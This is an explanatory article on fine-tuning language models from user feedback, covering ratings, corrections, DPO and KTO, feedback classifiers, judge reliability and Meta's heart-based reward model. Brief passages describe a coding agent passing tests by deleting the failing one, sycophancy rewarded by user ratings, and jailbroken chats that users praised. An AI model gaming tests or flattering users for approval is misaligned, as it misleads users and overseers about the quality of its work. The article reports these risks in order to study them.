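# Fine-tuning AI models on user feedback: data quality, manipulation and human review

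## What user feedback is and how a model is trained on it

User feedback is any signal about an AI model's output that comes from a user during ordinary use, such as a thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer, a rewritten paragraph, or a code suggestion that a programmer ignores. Companies collect these signals to measure their models, and some also use them to fine-tune the next version. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make some responses more probable and others less probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to responses.

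### What the signals contain

The simplest form of user feedback is a rating of a single response. In Meta's chatbot, for example, users can press and hold a message to react with a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. A heart or thumb rating records whether the user liked the response, but not why.

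A comparison gives a little more information. ChatGPT has sometimes offered two answers side by side, and the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures for every request. Since the responses being compared answer the same prompt, a hard question doesn't count against either of them. The user's choice produces a preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with one marked as better. The mark only ranks one response above the other, and Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both may be wrong.

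In a correction, the user states or shows what the output should have been. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies corrections that writing and coding assistants collect during ordinary use, when the user fixes a draft and the log keeps both versions. In an override, the person replaces or stops the system's decision, as when a driver takes back the wheel or a doctor dismisses a drug alert. The log then shows what the person did instead, but usually not what would have happened if the system's decision had stood.

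User feedback can be explicit, which people give on purpose through a control, or implicit, which is inferred from what they say or do next. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a code editor's autocomplete that handles over 400 million requests a day. The editor records whether the programmer accepts each suggestion. Implicit feedback is plentiful, and collecting it doesn't interrupt people with questions, which is why Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for it in chat logs in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. But the inference can be wrong, because a programmer may ignore a good suggestion when the phone rings.

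### Users and annotators

Most of the human judgments used to train the best-known chat models still come from annotators, whom companies pay to judge outputs under written guidelines. In Lambert's account, a company contracts with a vendor, and the instructions cover many corner cases and priorities. A smaller contract costs around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and teams expect to discard a good part of the early batches.

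Users give feedback for free, and there are far more of them than annotators. They also judge responses to their own real tasks. Someone who asked for a bug fix finds out whether it worked, while an annotator may only be able to say that it looks plausible. Han and colleagues add that expert annotators working from guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities.

A company can instruct annotators to reward a refusal when refusing is right, but users get no such guidelines and seldom put a heart on a refusal. As a result, Meta's model of heart reactions sometimes lowered the scores of valid refusals. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026), a study with eBay, describes feedback after release as potentially cheap, scalable and representative. It is doubtful that such feedback is representative, because Meta's hearts clustered in emotional bonding with the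 AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat on a warm note.

Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also rate the answers, since that encourages sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. User feedback carries this risk because the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer.

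Users may see only part of what the system did. A coding agent, for example, reads files, runs commands and then presents an edit. If it made the tests pass by deleting the one that failed, a user who looks only at the final message will probably be pleased.

### Four ways to turn judgments into weights

Supervised fine-tuning is the plainest. The developer supplies a prompt $x$ with a good response $y$, and training lowers the loss

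$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that response. Say a user corrects "Sydney" to "Canberra" as the capital of Australia. If the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61; at 0.8 it is 0.22. A thumbs-down on its own is no use here, because it comes without a better answer to imitate.

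A reward model gets around that. It is a separate model that predicts how well a response would be judged, as a single number $r$. Developers usually fit it to preference pairs with a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected one $y_r$:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

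In *Lecture 2* of a course that goes with the textbook, Lambert uses two explanations of why the sky is blue. One names Rayleigh scattering, and the other trails off into "it's basically just physics". If the reward model scores them 2.0 and 0.5, the difference of 1.5 gives an 82% chance that a judge picks the scattering answer. The training loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, or 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.70, and training would raise the scattering answer's score relative to the other's. Only the difference matters, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Users give thumbs and hearts to single responses rather than pairs, so Meta trained its reward model to predict whether each response would get a heart.

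Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to work. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often mix several rewards; OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and whether users like the answer among its considerations, and the company added thumbs data as a further reward in a GPT-4o update of April 2025 that it soon withdrew. A reward model is only a guess about people, though, and it gets less reliable as responses drift away from the kind it was fitted to. So the usual objective subtracts a penalty for drift:

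$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage of training. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses the new policy writes. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form, in which $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one:

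$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives a plain answer half the time and a flattering one the other half, and the reward model scores the flattering answer one point higher. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$, the trained model flatters 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it flatters more than 99.99% of the time. The penalty limits how far a bad reward shifts the model, but it doesn't fix the reward. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that some 2026 recipes for training agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop this penalty, and that rewards a program can verify are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models are. No program can verify a reward based on heart reactions, and Meta kept the penalty.

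Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. The trick is to solve the equation for $\pi^*$ for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and to put that into the Bradley-Terry formula. The awkward $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Write $\rho_c$ for the chosen response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and $\rho_r$ for the same ratio for the rejected response. The loss is then

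$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log \rho_c - \log \rho_r)\big).$$

The ratio $\rho_c$ measures how much more probable the chosen response has become since training began, $\rho_r$ does the same for the rejected one, and the loss falls as the gap widens. Before any training both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. Let the chosen response double in probability and the rejected one halve: with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss drops to 0.626. Now let the chosen response *fall* to a half and the rejected one to an eighth. The loss is again 0.626, since $\rho_c$ is still four times $\rho_r$ and nothing else counts. This happens in practice. The DPO chapter of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes runs in which both responses become less likely, and the probability can move to text that nobody judged at all. (Kahneman-Tversky optimization, or KTO, is a relative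 of DPO that needs only single responses marked good or bad.)

### Feedback on the model that is now in training

Data is on-policy when it comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. The reinforcement learning behind Cursor's autocomplete mathematically requires on-policy data, because it estimates how to change the weights by averaging over the model's own suggestions and their rewards, and the estimate holds only for the model that made those suggestions. Old samples are stale after one update, so Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain release each new version to users and wait for fresh reactions, a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

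A company that retrains a deployed model on last quarter's complaints may be correcting an earlier model's faults. Suppose the old model often invented citations and the current one rarely does. The log is full of complaints about citations, so training keeps correcting a fault that is mostly gone, perhaps until the model stops citing anything. The log also doesn't yet include the current model's new faults. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, give the risk of overcorrecting as one reason for retraining Cursor's coding agent on a five-hour cycle.

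Staying on-policy also seems to preserve the model's existing abilities. In a lecture, Lambert reports a visual navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues that trained models with compass directions and tested them with left and right. Reinforcement learning raised test accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. This was a single, deliberately difficult test, but other work in the lecture supports the same conclusion and attributes the difference to the on-policy data.

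It is less clear whether DPO needs responses from the model being tuned. The paper on the open model Tülu 3 found that DPO worked better when some of the responses in the pairs came from that model. But Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 later did well with pairs in which a large outside model wrote every chosen response and a tiny one wrote every rejected response.

### One complaint, from the click to the weights

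In an invented example, a woman asks a chat assistant how to remove duplicate rows in her spreadsheet program. The assistant writes two paragraphs on tidy data, then directs her to a Tools menu that the latest version of the program doesn't have. She clicks thumbs-down and types, "There is no Tools menu, it's under Data. And skip the lecture. Can you also make me a chart?"

Many complaints like hers never get that far. Tahaei found that current feedback tools are often hard to find and unclearly worded, and she could easily search the menus herself instead of leaving feedback. If she does click, the log may keep her thumbs-down but drop her comment. The log would then show that someone disliked the answer, but not whether the complaint was about length, tone or a menu.

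If the comment is kept intact, a person or another model has to interpret it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split such messages into parts and label each part as one of three types. "It's under Data" would be a Fix, something every valid answer must get right. "Skip the lecture" would be a Spec, a preference among valid answers. The chart would be a Null, a new request with nothing to learn from. Even the Fix doesn't apply to every user, because people on the older version still have a Tools menu. This problem is common. When Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model sort real feedback, it judged that only 47.9% should apply to everyone asking the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its decisions.

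Someone should also check that the user is right. A user who misremembers the menu sends the same kind of record as one who remembers it correctly, and so does a rival firm that files five hundred false complaints to make the assistant misdescribe the program.

Next the developer needs to turn the user's comment into a training example. A model might write two revised answers, one with her comment in view and one without, and a second model, the judge, might pick the better one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this step with errors they had planted, looking at cases where only the revision written with feedback had fixed the error. The judge picked that revision 80.9% of the time when a small model had written both, and 54.6% of the time when a stronger model had. On real conversations the figures were 54% and 34%, but there the automatic check of which answer was fixed agreed poorly with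 human reviewers, so the planted errors are the better evidence. If the judge picks the wrong revision, the corrected answer goes into the preference pair as the rejected one, and the user's complaint trains the model to repeat the mistake.

Even if the pair is correct, training on it changes weights that the model also uses for every other answer. The two answers also differ in more than the menu. The better one may be shorter or agree more readily with the user, and the model can learn any of those differences. The new version must then pass the company's tests. If it fails them for an unrelated reason, her fix is delayed or lost.

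### Changing the model or remembering the user

The assistant can store a preference like "skip the lecture" as a note outside the model, rather than training it into the weights, and retrieve it the next time the user asks something. This leaves everyone else's answers unchanged. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That feedback is useful for personalization, but training on it could wrongly teach the model that pasta recipes should be vegan in general. Some conditional preferences still end up in weights, though. Li and colleagues train a small add-on to the shared model that uses the request and the draft answer to determine when such a preference applies.

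Fine-tuning on user feedback changes the weights that everyone shares, so a wrong update reaches every user. To undo it, the company has to train the model again or go back to an older version. This is harder than fixing a wrong note in memory, which spoils only one person's answers until she deletes it.

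## Finding feedback in conversations and judging what it tells

Few users press a rating button, but many respond to an answer by repeating their question, correcting the model or typing an irritated "no". Before training on such a reply, a developer has to recognize it as feedback on the last answer and judge whether it holds for other users, both of which are harder than they seem.

### Five kinds of reply

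Later papers have mostly reused the scheme from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024). The scheme defines feedback as any part of a user's message that refers to the model's last response, and sorts it into five classes. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to scale a pancake recipe from four people to six, and the chatbot changes two eggs to four instead of three.

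| Class | What the user does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Asks for the same thing again | "I need the pancake recipe, but for six people." |
| Make aware with correction | Points out the error and how to fix it | "Two eggs for four people makes three for six." |
| Make aware without correction | Only points out that something is wrong | "That's not right." |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for detail or confirmation that was missing | "Are you sure about the eggs?" |
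| Positive feedback | Confirms or thanks | "Perfect, thanks!" |

A correction supplies part of the right answer. A complaint without a correction only marks the response as bad, which is enough for KTO. A rephrased request can yield a preference pair if the second answer was better than the first. A request for clarification is the weakest sign of a bad answer, because the answer may have been right but lacked detail. The scheme has no class for users who notice an error and move on without mentioning it, because nothing in the log shows that they noticed.

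One of the three researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log of a million chats with 25 models. Removing offensive and non-English chats left 223, and 77 of those contained a total of 101 cases of feedback. Rephrasings (37) and requests for clarification (24) were the most common types, and praise (9) was the least common. A second annotator reread part of the sample. The two annotators' agreement on what counted as feedback had a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

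A million chats are too many to read by hand, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, to find the feedback. The prompt describes the five classes and asks for the class and the user's exact words. A script then discards any output whose quoted words don't appear in a user's message. In the hand-read conversations, the model flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were real feedback. Its precision (the share of flagged passages that were right) was therefore 43%, and its recall (the share of real cases found) was 58%. When the class also had to be right, precision fell to 28% and recall to 38%, although the model never confused praise with complaints. Some of the errors are debatable. For example, one user asked how the chatbot worked and then, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model classified the second question as a request for clarification, while the human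 reader considered it a new question.

The class definitions mattered a great deal. When the prompt asked only for passages that revealed satisfaction, on a scale of 1 to 5, the model returned 693 passages, and none matched the human labels. Asking the model how confident it was didn't help either, since it gave 5 out of 5 to more than 96% of the passages it found.

The method produced 173,859 examples from the whole log, with about 15 complaints for every piece of praise. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on about 8,400 praised responses, and a human judge preferred the tuned models to the untuned ones in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. However, the untuned models had never been trained to chat. When the researchers trained the largest model on random chats from the same log, it beat its untuned version in 75% of GPT-4's comparisons, against 78% when trained on praised responses,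 so most of the gain came from training on chats of any kind. Adding complaints through KTO raised the 78% to 79%.

### What classifiers miss

Liu and colleagues labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. WildChat is a collection of chats that people shared in exchange for free access to GPT models. On the conversations that two of them both labelled, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 on whether a turn contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was praise, complaint or neither, and 0.60 on the full set of classes.

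In WildChat, 30 of 34 second turns contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 turns from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. Most of the feedback was negative. One likely reason is that conversations get long when people aren't getting what they want. *MonitrLLM*, a 2026 project that asked people about their own use of language models, is consistent with this. Conversations that its participants called failures averaged 6.1 user turns, compared with 3.1 for successful ones.

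Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini label the same turns, using a new prompt that included worked examples. It reached a precision of 61.1% and a recall of 35.9%. The error counts in the paper imply that about 67% of the turns contained feedback, so flagging every turn would have given a precision of 67% and missed nothing. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and a current model would probably do better, but disagreements among the annotators limit how much improvement anyone could measure.

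How much feedback a log contains also depends on how feedback is defined. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to search the same WildChat log for 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as gratitude or pointing out a factual error, and found them in only 12.8% of multi-turn conversations. Missed cases may explain part of the gap, but much of it probably comes from the different definitions. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a complaint about the first plot, but someone else might see it as the next step of the task. Human experts agreed with GPT-4o less on dissatisfaction (kappa 0.50) than on satisfaction (0.69), which matters because most of the feedback is complaints.

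In *MonitrLLM*, participants reported failure in 30.0% of conversations with follow-ups and 12.0% of those without. Failure was more common when there was a follow-up, but a developer who skipped the classifier and treated every follow-up as a bad sign would be wrong about 70% of the conversations that had one.

Annotators can agree with each other and still misread the user. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, using ChatGPT conversations whose users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. In the English set, 17.8% of 824 user messages came straight after such a response. When GPT-5.1 tried to identify these messages from their text alone, its precision, averaged over all levels of recall, was 25.9%, compared with 17.8% for random guessing. Its score fell to 19.9% when it also saw the chatbot's response. A small model fine-tuned for the task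 scored 33.1% from the user's message and 32.0% from the chatbot's response alone, so the user's words added little.

Two of their examples show why. A Japanese user who had asked about a television programme told the chatbot that it was wrong and that the programme was the one now airing on terrestrial television. An annotator would label that a correction, yet the user had not marked the response as dissatisfying. A Polish user who was dissatisfied sent nearly the same request again. Comparing a message with the user's previous one raised one detector's score from 20.0% to 32.8% in English, but it didn't bring the same improvement in Polish or Japanese. Those samples had only 20 and 26 conversations, so this is at most a hint of a difference between languages. The Japanese message is still useful for training because the developer can learn from it what the answer should have been about.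 But a reward model that learns satisfaction from chat logs, as WildReward does, requires evidence of how the user felt, and a correction is poor evidence of that.

### Praise for answers that should have been refusals

Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 user prompts per log whose answers had drawn praise, and a toxicity detector scored them slightly higher than random prompts. On reading them, the researchers saw users praising the model for going along with requests it should have refused. Many of the praised exchanges in LMSYS-Chat-1M were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, in which users complimented the model to get it to go further. A developer who trains a model towards praised responses would be including some of these as good examples.

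The effect varies with the source of the log. Prompts that drew praise in LMSYS-Chat-1M averaged 0.18 on a scale of prompt quality, compared with 0.31 for random prompts. The scale rewards qualities such as specificity and real-world use. In WildChat, prompts that drew praise scored slightly higher than random ones, 0.33 to 0.31. People went to the LMSYS site largely to test models, and some tested the models' limits, while WildChat's users mostly had work to do.

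Complaints look cleaner in this respect, so Liu and colleagues built their main experiment on them. Training on complaints would weaken the model's safety behaviour if users mainly complained about refusals, but refusals made up less than 3% of responses in both logs and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

### What the content of a complaint adds

A complaint like the one about the y-axis shows what an answer was missing, so it seems that training should use it. To test this, Liu and colleagues took conversations with complaints and had GPT-4o-mini answer the original request again in two ways, from scratch and after reading the first answer and the complaint. They fine-tuned two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 answers of one kind or the other. GPT-4 then graded the fine-tuned models' answers on two benchmarks. MTBench has 80 short two-part questions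 that people wrote for the benchmark. WildBench has long, detailed requests from real users, and the researchers used 500 of them.

| Log and model | MTBench, from scratch | MTBench, with complaint | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
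| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the complaint helped in three cases out of four on MTBench and made no difference in the other. On WildBench it hurt every time, and both Vicuna models scored below the 26.0 that Vicuna had scored before any training. Choosing conversations with complaints didn't help there either, since from-scratch answers to randomly chosen prompts worked at least as well.

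Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following the request. This is plausible because each training prompt contains only the original request, while the target answer includes whatever the user asked for afterwards. The model therefore learns to add things the request didn't mention.

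In September 2026 Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that the graders are at fault, not the feedback. They took 500 hard questions with answers by OpenAI's o3 and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each answer, in four different ways. In one illustration, a database command that should delete inactive users loses its condition and deletes all users. A model then revised each faulty answer with or without a short complaint that explained the fix.

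Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors when given the complaint and 86.3% without it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the rates were 77.9% and 42.7% in the paper's text but 80.8% and 49.2% in its tables, a gain of more than 30 points either way. Complaints that named the problem but not the fix helped less, adding about 6 points for Gemini and 17 for Qwen. A bare "Wrong.", which carries roughly as much information as a thumbs-down, added about 3 and 10 points.

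Yet when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared Gemini 3 Flash's two revisions, it preferred the one written without the complaint 37.8% of the time and the one written with it 27.2% of the time, and called the rest ties. This is partly legitimate, since both revisions often fixed the error. But even when only the revision written with the complaint fixed the error, the judge did not choose it almost half the time.

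The judge can detect these errors when they are the only difference between two texts. Given an original answer and its corrupted copy, it picked the original at least 96.6% of the time. Two revisions, however, differ in many ways. A model with no complaint to act on focuses more on tone and layout, and the judge seems to reward that polish. In a further test, the researchers took answers that were still wrong after a first revision and had them revised again, with or without the complaint. In 123 cases, only the revision made with the complaint fixed the answer, and the judge picked that revision in 34.2% of them.

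Judges also tend to miss errors that they couldn't have fixed themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where it had managed the fix unaided, and 72.2% where it had needed the complaint. This is a problem for a company that lets a model grade its training data, because the most valuable complaints are about faults the model can't find by itself, and its grader is most likely to get those wrong. A much stronger judge helps, but a company training the strongest model available doesn't have one. In a small trial with the open model GPT-OSS-20B as reviser, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 95.2% of the time.

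Shi and colleagues had already found something similar in 2024. GPT-4 often rated a model's default answer above one written to suit the user, until they gave it the user's stated preferences as a checklist. The checklist makes the judge account for the user's complaint, but also makes it treat the complaint as correct.

The 2026 reply's results on real conversations, unlike those on planted errors, have the same weakness. In the real conversations, the share of complaints resolved rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. But without planted errors there is no known right answer to check against, and the measure captures only whether the revision did what the user wanted. A model that has read the complaint will do better on that, even when the user is mistaken. The measure also agreed with human checkers much less on real conversations (kappa 0.24,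 from 63 cases) than on planted errors (0.81).

It is also unclear whether the judge was wrong on the real conversations. It preferred the revisions the large model wrote without feedback by 55.4% to 32.5%, but it was not shown the complaints, so it had to infer what each user had found lacking. Liu and colleagues had used an open reward model to score answers both with and without the complaint shown. When it was shown, answers written with the complaint beat from-scratch answers 48% of the time on LMSYS-Chat-1M and 44% on WildChat. When it was hidden, they won only 19% and 9% of the time. Hiding the complaint therefore accounts for much of the apparent failure, but showing it only brought the two kinds of answer close to even.

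The 2026 experiments also involved no training, and the drop on WildBench was a training result. The same GPT-4 judge graded both benchmarks, so a simple taste for polish doesn't explain why scores rose on one and fell on the other. Perhaps the judge misses more on hard questions, but neither paper tests that. What the planted errors do establish is that a correct complaint helps a model repair the answer in front of it. It is a further step to improve answers to other people's questions by training on such repairs, and the evidence for that is much weaker. (Some methods do without the judge, such as the one in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), which learns from follow-up messages directly.)

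### Complaints that hold for one person

A complaint can be correct and clear but still wrong to train on, like the request to make the pasta recipe vegan. To filter out such cases, Don-Yehiya and colleagues told Gemini 3 Flash to count a complaint as general if it concerned a factual error, faulty logic, a safety problem or missing crucial information, but not if it concerned taste or personal circumstances. Of the real complaints, 47.9% passed this test. A human reviewer agreed with most of the model's verdicts but could see them and the reasoning behind them, which makes agreement easier, so the true error rate may be higher than the rate of disagreement.

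Li and colleagues' sorting into Fix, Spec and Null is stricter. In real conversations, only 19.4% of the message parts were Fixes (requirements), while 42.9% were Specs (optional preferences) and 37.7% were Nulls. Li and colleagues sort parts of messages and the other paper sorts whole complaints, but by either count, more than half of what users write back shouldn't become a default for everyone.

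Li and colleagues also compared real feedback with the simulated feedback used in many experiments, where a language model plays the user. A separate model judged whether each first reply was relevant, specific and possible to act on. It passed 97.0% of the simulated replies and 50.4% of the real ones. Tests with simulated users are therefore likely to make any method look better than it would with real users. The planted-error experiments have this problem too, because the model that inserted each error also wrote the complaint about it.

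Ignoring the distinction can make a model worse. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on whole follow-up messages from real conversations, its score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, fell from 82.6% to 79.8%. Their own method, which separates the parts, raised it to 86.4%. But the two methods differ in several ways. A narrower comparison isolates the effect of optional preferences. Training Qwen3-8B to follow them by default, along with the requirements, gave 82.9%, against 84.4% for the requirements alone. With Ministral3-14B, including the preferences gave a slightly higher score, 67.6% against 67.3%. Training on optional preferences may therefore do harm, but the effect wasn't consistent across the two models.

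The wording of a complaint often doesn't show how widely it applies. Suppose someone asks when their tax return is due and then writes, "It's 31 January, not 15 April." The correction is right for someone filing online in Britain but wrong for most people in the United States, so the useful lesson for the model may be to ask which country the person lives in. A complaint that seems personal can also apply widely. The prompt that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used gives "Make it shorter" as an example of a purely personal complaint, but if half of the people who ask a certain question reply that the answer is too long, the default answer is too long. A classifier that reads one complaint at a time can't detect this, so a developer would have to count how many different people make the same complaint.

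## Training on ratings, reactions and acceptance

A thumbs-up, a heart or an accepted code suggestion needs less interpretation than a written complaint but contains far less information, because it records only a yes or no about one response. Some developers train the model directly on these labels, and others first use them to train a reward model.

### Learning directly from thumbs

DPO needs two answers to compare, but an ordinary thumbs-down rates only one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a loss that does not need the second answer. The loss draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. In their account, people measure gains and losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before.

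Write $\rho$ for the policy-to-reference probability ratio from the DPO loss. KTO gives each response a value $v$:

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\log\rho - z_0)\big) & \text{if the user liked it} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \log\rho)\big) & \text{if the user disliked it} \end{cases}$$

The loss is the average of $\lambda - v$, where $\lambda$ is $\lambda_D$ for liked responses and $\lambda_U$ for disliked ones. These weights set how much each kind of example counts. The reference point $z_0$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted overall from the reference model. The number $\beta$ controls how quickly the value $v$ levels off.

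Before training, $\log\rho$ and $z_0$ are both zero, and with $\lambda_D = 1$ a liked response has a loss of 0.5. If the response's probability doubles while the model otherwise stays the same, the loss falls to 0.483 with $\beta = 0.1$. But if the model has also drifted enough to raise $z_0$ to $\log 2$, the loss is still 0.5. Raising the probability of a liked response therefore lowers the loss only if the model doesn't drift just as far in general, which pushes training towards whatever is specific to that response.

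Calculating $z_0$ exactly would mean generating fresh responses at every step, which is slow. The training code instead uses a biased estimate that takes little compute. It pairs each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the pairs' log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero.

KTO can also correct for lopsided data by weighting liked and disliked responses differently. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ so that $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ lies between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of liked and disliked responses. In the LMSYS-Chat-1M log, complaints outnumbered praise by about 15 to 1, so each piece of praise should count 15 to 22 times as much as a complaint.

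To test KTO on unbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good examples before training the open model Llama-7B, and KTO still beat DPO trained on the full set. They also tested KTO with only one response per prompt from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of rated answers, which cut the data by 72%. GPT-4 rated the resulting model's answers above the dataset's own good answers 63.1% of the time, against 60.0% for DPO trained on all the pairs. Both figures have margins of error of nearly four points, so the result is closer to a tie than a win, but even a tie is good news for developers who have only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

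The gains also depended heavily on the task. With a different model and dataset, KTO trained on one response per prompt scored 50.0% on school mathematics problems, compared with 40.0% for DPO, but the two were level on general knowledge and nearly level on coding. The choice of weights also matters. Raising $\lambda_D$ from 1 to 1.33, still within the recommended range, lowered the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 45.4%.

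All these datasets began as comparisons that the researchers split into single good and bad responses, and real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are noisier. KTO offers some protection against wrong labels, because an example changes the weights less and less once the model has moved far from its label. If most ratings for a kind of answer are negative, one stray thumbs-up eventually has almost no effect. This protection is absent at the start of training, when every $\log\rho$ is zero and a wrong label changes the weights as much as a right one. The same mechanism can also make training ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better than KTO on clean comparisons.

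*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the loss to programs, using labels from running the code. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends it to models that refine a whole passage in steps rather than writing it token by token. Evidence from real chat logs is more limited. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, for example, got a one-point gain from adding complaints.

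### A model that predicts hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot can react to a message with a heart but have no matching negative reaction. If a message has no heart, the user may have disliked it or may never press hearts. Meta's reward model is therefore a classifier that can only separate messages with a heart from those without one.

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as good or bad, and related to long-term satisfaction. To test the link to satisfaction, they checked which reactions on a person's first day predicted that they would still be using the chatbot 8 to 14 days later, after adjusting for factors such as how many prompts they had sent. A ten-point higher share of hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. This is weak support for training on hearts. Thumbs-down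 was about as strong a predictor, in the opposite direction. Also, people who already enjoy talking to a chatbot are likely both to press hearts and to come back, in which case getting more hearts wouldn't make anyone stay.

The training set had one million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. Hearts are so rare that a classifier that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time, so Meta raised their share in the training set to 10%.

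This changes what the scores mean. Take a million real messages: about 1,000 have hearts and 999,000 don't. If Meta kept all the hearts and thinned the rest evenly until hearts made up 10%, it would keep 9,000 of the others, or one in 111. A score of 0.5 describes messages that have one heart for every message without one in the thinned data. In reality there are 111 without one, so the true chance is 1 in 112, or about 0.9%. For any score $s$,

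$$p = \frac{s}{s + 111\,(1-s)}.$$

A score of 0.1 converts to 0.1%, the average rate. The conversion never changes which of two responses scores higher, so it makes no difference to a developer who only picks the highest-scoring of several candidates, but it matters to anyone who reads the score as a probability or adds it to another reward.

The data never includes two answers to the same prompt, as the usual preference pairs do, so the classifier might learn which conversations attract hearts instead of which answers do. Han and colleagues tested this on a public set of preference pairs by deleting one response from each pair and training on the rest. This model ranked pairs only 3% less accurately than one trained on intact pairs, and the gap nearly disappeared with more than 100,000 examples. Learning was easier in this test than it would be with Meta's own data, because the test's labels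 came from deliberate comparisons, while a missing heart usually means nothing.

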